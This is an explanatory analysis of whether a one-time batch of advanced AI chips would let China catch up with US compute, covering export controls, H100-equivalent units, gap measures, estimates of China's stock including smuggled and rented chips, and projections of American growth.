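# Would a one-time influx of AI chips let China catch up while both China and the United States keep building?

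## The question and the quantities it depends on

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, and companies buy them by the hundred thousand to build and run AI models. Few firms can make them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that the chips contain billions of tiny transistors, require some of the most sophisticated factories in the world, and depend on a specialised memory that is in short supply. The United States has far more of this computing power, or "compute", than China, and both countries add more every year.

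Suppose China receives a large, one-time batch of advanced chips through a sale or a burst of smuggling. The jump in its total compute might let China catch up permanently, or the gap might reopen as both countries keep building. The outcome depends on a few quantities that people often confuse. Below, "the leading state" means the side with more compute, currently the United States, and "the trailing state" means the side with less, currently China.

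### What compute is for

Developers use their chips for research, training and running finished models, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a data project of the research group Epoch AI. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running the model for users is called inference or deployment. Phillips-Robins notes in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at all three.

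A country with much less compute can still train one excellent model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but its costs per unit are higher and it is less able to experiment or serve a large market. RAND also compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on how much compute an economy has to run them.

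*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a different lesson from the same fact, arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. CSIS judged that China could already match a training cluster of 100,000 chips, then the largest in the United States. But it expected a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued, and at that scale the national total would start to limit even a country that concentrated all its chips.

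### The export controls

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain tools for making them. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, recounts this history and gives the reasons for them: military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. The controls also cover some chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so they can apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the 2022 limits covered any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. Nvidia responded with slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed within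 the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau revised the limits and added more chipmaking tools to the controls. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. According to RAND, Chinese firms had stockpiled several years' supply of HBM by then because word of the restriction had leaked in July.

Washington loosened one of its chip export restrictions in January 2026, when it began considering licences for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that in the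 same week the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. A large one-time delivery is therefore a real possibility, but either government can stop it.

### Stocks, flows and units

A city's bus fleet illustrates most of the terms. The buses in working order today are a stock, and the buses the city buys in a year are a flow. If a neighbouring city makes a one-time gift of fifty used buses, the fleet is larger from then on, but the gift by itself doesn't change how many buses the city buys next year. Buses also wear out, so some of each year's purchases only replace scrapped ones.

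A side's compute stock is all the AI computing power it has in working order at a given time, and its compute flow is the computing power it adds in a year. An infusion is a one-time addition to the trailing state's stock on top of its ordinary flow. Because the stock includes only working chips, the H200s in Hong Kong add nothing to China's stock until someone installs them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the delay between delivery and operation at weeks or months even in ordinary cases.

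The ratio of two states' compute stocks can differ greatly from the ratio of their flows in the same year. Suppose the leading state has 90 units of compute and the trailing state has 10, and each adds 30 during the year. Their flows are equal, so the flow ratio is 1. Their stocks are now 120 and 40, so the leading state has three times as much compute.

The best-known estimate of what chip sales would do compares how much AI compute each country would add in a year, leaving out the chips it already owned. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, cites the estimate as a change in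 *installed* compute, which includes chips already owned. That would be a far more drastic claim, so it helps to check which of the two a figure measures.

Chips differ in performance, so analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips. The H100e total is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Speed here means the rate of calculations on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so in Epoch AI's example a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e.

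Chip counts can mislead badly because chips differ in power. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a threefold lead, but noted that the real gap was wider because the American chips were more powerful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts China's purchases of roughly 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy the export rules, into only about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

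H100e is a decent guide to training capacity but a rougher one to deployment, because it measures arithmetic, and inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models to users. The H200 counts as about one H100e because it shares the H100's processor, even though it has more and faster memory. The discrepancy also appears in the totals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

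Hardware is only part of what makes models better. Better algorithms also help, by getting the same result from fewer calculations. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory with 10 units of physical compute and an algorithm that halves the work has as much effective compute as one with 20 units and the old algorithm.

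Whether this helps the trailing state depends on who has the better algorithms. *Why America Wins*, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project defends its own scenario of the US-China race, argues that neither side can keep a large algorithmic advantage. Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and rivals learn a good deal from using each other's models. If both sides have the same algorithms, the multiplier cancels, and the ratio of effective compute equals the ratio of physical compute.

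### Four ways to measure a gap

Even when both stocks are measured in the same unit, "the gap" can mean at least four things: the difference between the stocks, their ratio, the trailing state's share of the total, or the compute lag, which is how long ago the leading state had the stock that the trailing state has now. The table uses invented stocks of 90 and 10, which have tripled every year for some time and continue to do so. Its last row adds an infusion of 30 to the trailing state's stock at the end of the year.

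| | Leading state | Trailing state | Difference | Compute ratio | Trailing state's share of the two | Compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 80 | 9 | 10% | 2 years |
| One year later | 270 | 30 | 240 | 9 | 10% | 2 years |
| One year later, with the infusion | 270 | 60 | 210 | 4.5 | 18% | 1.4 years |

The lag at the start is two years because the leading state had 30 units one year earlier and 10 the year before that. After a year of tripling on both sides, the difference has grown from 80 to 240, while the ratio, the trailing state's share and the lag are unchanged. A writer could therefore accurately cite the difference to argue that the United States is pulling away, or the ratio to argue that the race is stable. With the infusion, the difference still more than doubles from its starting value, but the ratio halves, the trailing state's share nearly doubles, and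 the lag shrinks by more than seven months.

The ratio and the lag usually move together, but when growth speeds up or slows down, the lag can change while the ratio stays the same. Suppose there is no infusion and, in the year after the second row, both stocks only double, to 540 and 60. The ratio is still 9, but the leading state last had 60 units about 2.4 years earlier, so the lag has lengthened.

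Published accounts switch freely between these measures. RAND's chart shows the United States with 77% of compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, but its text gives a figure of roughly ten times. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* criticizes current export controls for not protecting the relative US advantage in compute, which is a concern about the ratio rather than the difference.

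AI Futures Project assigns the United States 75% of the world's advanced chips and China 15%, a fivefold ratio, yet puts China only three to six months behind. The lag is this short because, in the group's scenario, China puts two thirds of its chips, 10% of the world total, into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The ratio between the two strongest projects is then only 1.5 to 2.

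Those three to six months are also a capability lag, which is how long ago the leading state's best models performed as well as the trailing state's best models do now. Epoch AI has measured this lag from test results and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Compute lag and capability lag need not be equal, and converting one into the other requires further assumptions.

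### What the dispute is about

Some analysts expect a large chip sale to erase most of the American lead. At IFP's lowest figure, a flow ratio of 1.2, the two countries would add nearly equal amounts of compute for a year. CFR estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. CFR also says that allowing H200 sales effectively ended the policy, in force since 2022, of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has a stake in the answer, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up.

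The opposing view is that American growth will swamp any single delivery. In the table's example, an infusion of 30 equals a third of the leading state's stock at the start, a ninth after one year and a twenty-seventh after two. The buildout behind such growth is large, with ABC News citing an International Energy Agency count of more than $400 billion in capital spending by five technology companies in 2025 and an expected further rise of 75% in 2026. Phillips-Robins thinks a couple of hundred thousand H200s would leave the United States with a large advantage, partly because many of them would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. But he thinks millions of chips could upend the race. AI Futures Project expected the two countries' shares to hold through 2027, but it assumed export controls would stay in place, so its forecast is weak evidence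 about what happens after a big sale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

A third camp focuses on China's own chip production. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has said that China is "right behind us". Epoch AI acknowledges China's progress in chip design but says the country cannot yet manufacture at the necessary scale. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly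 enforced its controls.

The Trump administration has argued that Nvidia's sales to China would slow Huawei by taking customers and revenue from it. IFP replies that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand anyway and that Beijing will guarantee it buyers, so imported chips would add to China's compute without displacing many of Huawei's. If the administration is right, a one-time influx would reduce the number of chips China adds each year afterward, and a calculation that holds that number fixed will overstate how long the gap with the United States stays narrower.

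These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on a different quantity in the same calculation: the size of the infusion, the leading state's flow of new compute, or the trailing state's. The calculation therefore starts by measuring both states' existing stocks, projecting their flows and specifying the infusion. It then tracks the compute lag over time, with and without the infusion, and converts it into a capability lag. The last step is to ask whether a temporary jump in compute could change later growth.

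## Measuring how much compute each side has now

No public register lists the AI chips in either country, so analysts infer the totals from other records. The most detailed counts are for the end of 2025, when the world had roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Estimates of China's share then range from 5% to 14%, mostly because analysts count different things.

### Four kinds of evidence

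Estimates usually start with company accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips of each model a designer sold from the designer's revenue, chip prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are harder to count. Epoch has no revenue model for them and warns readers not to take its ranges too literally. Sales records also don't account for chips that later fail.

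Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate where chips go by tracking its exports in customs records and adding China's own production. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data, reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had 18% of the chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. A chip that Microsoft runs in Europe counts as European in customs data, which track location, and as American in ownership data.

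Satellite images let analysts check individual sites without relying on anyone's paperwork. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch was tracking more than 60 large sites, finished or under construction, in July 2026. Together they represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute. Only three were in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data as a lower bound because outsiders know so little about China's sites, so the low count doesn't mean China has almost no compute.

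The last kind of evidence is electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into 1.7 million H100e. The conversion depends heavily on which chips use the power. By Epoch's figures, an H100 draws 700 watts, while an H20 draws 400 watts but provides only 0.15 H100e, so H20s need about 2,700 watts to provide one H100e.

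This is why the same ownership data can give China very different shares of world compute, depending on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, puts China at 11.5% by power and about 5% in H100e. H20s make up about a fifth of the compute in China's legally imported and Huawei-made chips, but about two fifths of the power. Power is the right unit for planning an electricity grid, but using it to compare what the two countries can compute makes the American lead look about half as large as it is.

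### What the published figures include

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%. The Chinese total covered chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It left out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its dataset on 30 April, about three weeks after publishing the estimate, so the current data give a larger Chinese share than the commonly quoted 5%.

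ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers could use 2.8 million H100e in total, or 14% of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This consists of 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and about 1 million rented abroad.

The two estimates are closer than their headlines suggest. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Huawei chips (700,000 H100e) add up to 1.16 million H100e, which is close to Epoch's "just over 5%" of 20 million, or just over 1 million. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 H100e from other Chinese chipmakers, led by Alibaba, as well as smuggled and rented chips. However, much of the agreement exists because ChinaTalk took its Huawei and Nvidia numbers largely from Epoch.

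There are two rough checks on ChinaTalk's total. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known workloads and also got about 2.8 million H100e, though the article acknowledges a good deal of guesswork. A reader of the original article pointed to a Chinese official's speech claiming 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) by the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. ChinaTalk counts about 1.4 million H100e inside China excluding smuggled chips, which falls between those two values, so the official figure is roughly consistent with its count.

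Later estimates are ratios. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives the United States a 9-to-1 advantage in compute. In December 2026, the Institute for Progress projected a ratio of about 8 to 1 in the compute each country uses, and 10 to 1 between the top five laboratories on each side.

### Smuggled chips

The largest uncertainty about the chips inside China is how many were smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute Epoch thinks China had. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

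Epoch estimated the quantity of smuggled compute twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China. For the first estimate, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100e.

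Epoch estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and allowed for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave 700,000 H100e. Epoch then averaged the two results, giving more weight to the diversion evidence. The combined median is still closer to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails, which pull the median up when the two are averaged.

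The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling. Two of the documented cases, those of Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, also account for about nine tenths of the alleged compute. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 lies well within Epoch's range, but both estimates draw on the same earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

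Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, well within Epoch's estimate for all smuggling routes.

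Smuggling seems to have grown since then. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch's median estimate for all earlier years combined. The trade category also covers ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues point out that the average declared value, $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, is far too high for those. They believe more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China in total. If that figure includes cooling and other overheads, which roughly double a chip's own power draw, it would be enough for about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100e would be higher if many of the chips are newer.

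### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimates this rented compute at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, making it the largest of its four categories. The largest single part is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can even legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

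The true figure could be far from ChinaTalk's. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 16 million H100e that large American cloud providers own, subtracts what American laboratories use, and estimates that between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of the remainder could be going to China. At the upper bound, Chinese companies would be using more of the providers' compute than everyone else combined, which is hard to believe. The bound is that high because cloud providers don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

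Rented chips can also be counted twice, since most of them already appear in an American company's total. Analysts who credit them to China should subtract them from the American side. People also disagree about how useful rented chips are. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending data over long distances rules out large training runs on them. A reader replied that delay is no obstacle, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

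It makes sense to count rented compute separately when assessing a chip sale, because the owner or the US government can cut off access, and a company that receives its own chips may stop renting.

### Paper speed and real performance

H100e undervalues the H20 for serving users, so an analyst interested in deployment might count each of China's 1.5 million H20s as a full H100. That would add almost 1.3 million H100e to China's stock. Making this adjustment only for China would be too generous to it, because many American chips also have faster memory than the H100.

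Software problems, however, make Chinese chips less useful than their specifications suggest. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. The problem affects a growing part of China's stock, since Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the country's leading source of compute on paper. Smuggled Nvidia chips have a similar but milder problem, because Nvidia won't service them. None of these analysts gives a measured estimate of how much less useful Chinese chips are, so an outsider can at best try a few values and see how much the answer changes.

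### The largest laboratories and the largest sites

National totals include much compute that has little to do with building frontier models. Google and Meta, for example, use many of their chips for search and advertising. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, or about two fifths of what American companies owned. The individual estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI's figure could be between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

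Chinese laboratories' compute is harder to measure. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would mean roughly 500,000 H100e for a Chinese rival to OpenAI. The Institute for Progress's 10 to 1 ratio, applied to the same date, would mean only about 600,000 H100e for China's top five laboratories combined. Both ratios can be correct only if one Chinese laboratory has most of the group's compute, so they probably use different definitions or dates.

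At the end of 2025, China had enough compute to make the concentration that CSIS describes a real possibility. It had about 2 million H100e in the country, including smuggled chips and those from all Chinese makers, which was slightly more than OpenAI used. Matching OpenAI would have taken nearly all of that compute, leaving little to run models for anyone else.

China is far from that degree of concentration. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all the legally imported and Huawei-made chips in China at the end of 2025.

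Epoch estimates when each building at Horinger started running by checking satellite images for spinning cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars. One building was running in June 2025, with 19,000 H100e. The site reached 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and Epoch expects 104,000 by late December. Epoch calculates these numbers by estimating the site's power from the cooling equipment and other evidence, and assuming that the racks are filled with older Ascend chips. Its power estimate for August was 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet needs per H100e.

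The ratio between these two sites is about 14 to 1. The site ratio is a poor estimate of the national ratio because it depends on how each country distributes its chips as well as how many it has.

### A starting ratio

The most useful comparison for judging a chip sale is between all the working chips inside China, whatever their source, and all the chips American companies own. The Chinese total includes smuggled chips because Chinese developers use them. According to 何, Epoch put the American share at about 75% of the world total at the end of 2025, or 15 million H100e. The table starts with the narrowest count of China's chips, builds up to the recommended count in the third row, and then changes one choice at a time. Stocks are in millions of H100e, and the ratios use unrounded figures.

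| What counts as China's compute, end of 2025 | United States | China | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips only | 15 | 1.2 | 13 |
| Plus smuggled chips, at Epoch AI's median | 15 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Plus other Chinese chipmakers (recommended) | 15 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Recommended, with smuggling at 290,000 | 15 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Recommended, with smuggling at 1.6 million | 15 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
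| Recommended, with Chinese-made chips at half their paper speed | 15 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| Recommended, with each H20 equal to one H100 | 15 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Recommended, with 1 million H100e rented from American owners | 14 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

These figures are almost a year old, and the ratio has probably risen since. Epoch found that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world total would grow from 20 million H100e to about 52 million by December 2026. If American companies got 78% of the additional 32 million, their share in customs data for the first half of the year, they now have about 40 million.

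China's share of the new chips is less certain. If China got 10%, its average since 2022, it has 5.2 million H100e and the ratio is 7.7. If it got 5%, it has 3.6 million and the ratio is 11. The stalled H200 shipments and the rising American share suggest it got less than 10%, but evidence of heavy smuggling in 2026 suggests it got more than 5%. The midpoint, 7.5%, gives China 4.4 million H100e.

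A reasonable starting point for December 2026 is therefore 40 million H100e for the United States and 4.4 million for China, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The ratio could range from 5 to 13 depending on the choices in the table. The world total could well be higher, since Liang's figures imply about 44 million already in July, but a higher total would raise both stocks and barely change the ratio. Counting rented chips as Chinese would change it more. Moving 1 million H100e from the American side to the Chinese side lowers the ratio from 9 to about 7.

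## Projecting the leading state's growth

American companies own about 40 million H100e in December 2026, and their total in 2030 depends on how quickly they add chips. Published growth rates range from 1.25-fold to more than threefold a year. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the future, but a good part of it arises because analysts measure different years, or because some measure the stock of chips and others the flow of new ones.

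### From sales to a growth rate

Analysts convert a chip designer's revenue into a compute flow by estimating how many chips it sold and converting that number into H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at roughly $43,000 each, or $23 billion. Each B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so these sales added 1.37 million H100e. The year's flow is the total H100e from every chip model over four quarters, and dividing it by the previous year's flow gives the growth factor.

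Capital spending gives a rougher estimate of the same number. The growth in compute purchased equals the growth in spending times the improvement in compute per dollar. In Epoch's data, an H100 costs about $25,000 and a B300 costs $17,000 per H100e, so a fixed budget buys nearly 50% more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year. The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, which implies that the compute they buy grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). New compute actually grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so this method can be off by a fair margin. Either chips improved faster than usual that year or the companies put more of their budgets into chips.

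### Why the stock follows the flow

Epoch AI's two best-known growth figures are 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1) and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both are trends in the compute sold each quarter, although the higher figure is usually presented as the growth of the world's total computing capacity. They differ mainly in the period they cover. The higher figure includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

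Growth of 2.5-fold a year is the better starting point for a projection from today. It is also closer to the longer-term rate, since Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

A stock can outgrow its additions for a while, but not for long. Suppose a country starts with 10 units of compute and adds 20, so its stock triples to 30. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, it adds 50 and then 125. The stock rises to 80 and then 205, which is growth of 2.67-fold and then 2.56-fold. Additions soon make up most of the stock, so the stock can only grow about as fast as they do. In general, if the stock grew by a factor G this year and additions grow by a factor g, next year's stock growth is

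1 + g × (1 − 1/G)

and repeating the calculation brings G steadily closer to g. The world's stock roughly followed this example. It tripled in 2025, and Epoch's most recent figure for growth over a year is 2.6-fold.

Sales figures also overstate the number of working chips. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay makes the working stock smaller but doesn't change its growth rate. While the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of it, so retiring them hardly matters. It would matter much more if growth stopped.

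### The American flow in 2026

Nvidia's sales alone understate what the United States is adding, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. For Amazon and AMD, the table extends Epoch's quarterly estimates from late 2025, so its figures for both are probably too low.

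| Chip designer | Flow in 2026, millions of H100e | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 | Epoch AI's estimate for the year |
| Google | 6 | First quarter equal to the second, fourth equal to the third |
| Amazon | 1.6 | Quarterly rate of late 2025 |
| AMD | 0.8 | Quarterly rate of the third quarter of 2025 |
| Total | 31 | |

Huawei's output brings the world total to about 32 million H100e, the same as the increase implied by 2.6-fold growth from 20 million. Both numbers come largely from Epoch's data, so the match shows that the arithmetic is consistent but is little evidence that the data are right.

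The largest entry is also the least certain. At 2.5 H100e each, 5.9 million B300s would provide only 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's figure of 23 million must therefore either include many deliveries of Rubin, Nvidia's newest and much faster generation, or use a higher conversion rate for recent chips. Epoch AI noted in October that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. If the 15 million figure were right, the American stock would now be about 34 million H100e instead of 40 million.

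Some of these chips go to other countries. If the American share was 78%, as in customs data for the first half of the year, about 25 million of the 32 million H100e ended up in the United States. The line between American and foreign chips is not entirely clear, because American companies also own or rent chips abroad. For example, Epoch AI's list of large sites includes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI will use. The plan was for 250,000 H100e there by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028.

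More such projects would reduce the American share, but slowly. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will be just under 70% in 2031. A decline from 75% to 70% over five years would lower an American growth rate of 2.5 to only about 2.46, so American growth depends far more on how fast world supply grows than on how countries divide it.

### What spending and construction imply

Capital spending has grown even faster in 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, an 87% increase. Other totals are lower, partly because they date from earlier in the year. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. With chips improving 30% a year, Vanguard's numbers imply that additions grew about 2.4-fold, which matches the increase from roughly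 13 million H100e in 2025 to 32 million this year.

Vanguard's consensus forecast then flattens, with spending at $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Forecasters badly underestimated 2026 spending, so they may be underestimating the later years too, but if spending does plateau, growth would slow markedly.

The largest data centres show how quickly builders can concentrate chips. Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The record was 100,000 H100e in September 2024, at the first Colossus site in Tennessee, and Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Because chips have become more efficient, the record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

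The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100e. Growth in the largest site from 1.1 million to 3.7 million H100e in 18 months is about 2.2-fold a year, well below the recent pace. However, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company could still start a bigger one and have it running by then. The size of the largest site is also a weak guide to the national total, since a company can set a new record by putting more of its chips in one place.

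The biggest American AI laboratories have been growing faster than the country as a whole, so national growth rates understate how fast they are expanding. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. If their compute grows a third faster than the world's, their share doubles in about two and a half years. Eventually they will have little left to take from other users, and their growth will have to fall to that of the total supply.

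### What could slow the buildout

A data centre can't use its chips until it has electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, mostly in places with favourable rules, such as Texas. Most of the capacity that will open by the end of 2028 should therefore already have approval. In the paper's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. This gives companies good reason to pay for expensive on-site generation instead of waiting for the grid.

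Delays in getting power lower the growth rate only if they keep getting longer. If every delivery slipped by three months while additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be about 20% smaller at any given date but would still grow 2.5-fold a year. There are some signs that delays might lengthen. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing 6 gigawatts (GW) under construction in North America's primary data-centre markets at the end of 2025, down from 6.4 GW a year earlier. This count covers data centres of all kinds and misses remote AI sites, so it is weak evidence that the AI buildout has stalled.

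Chip components may be a firmer limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes an increasingly strained supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging (joining processors and memory into one chip). According to a Jefferies analysis reported in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), only three companies now dominate memory production, which lets them charge more. With higher memory prices, each dollar of capital spending would buy less compute than the 30% rule predicts.

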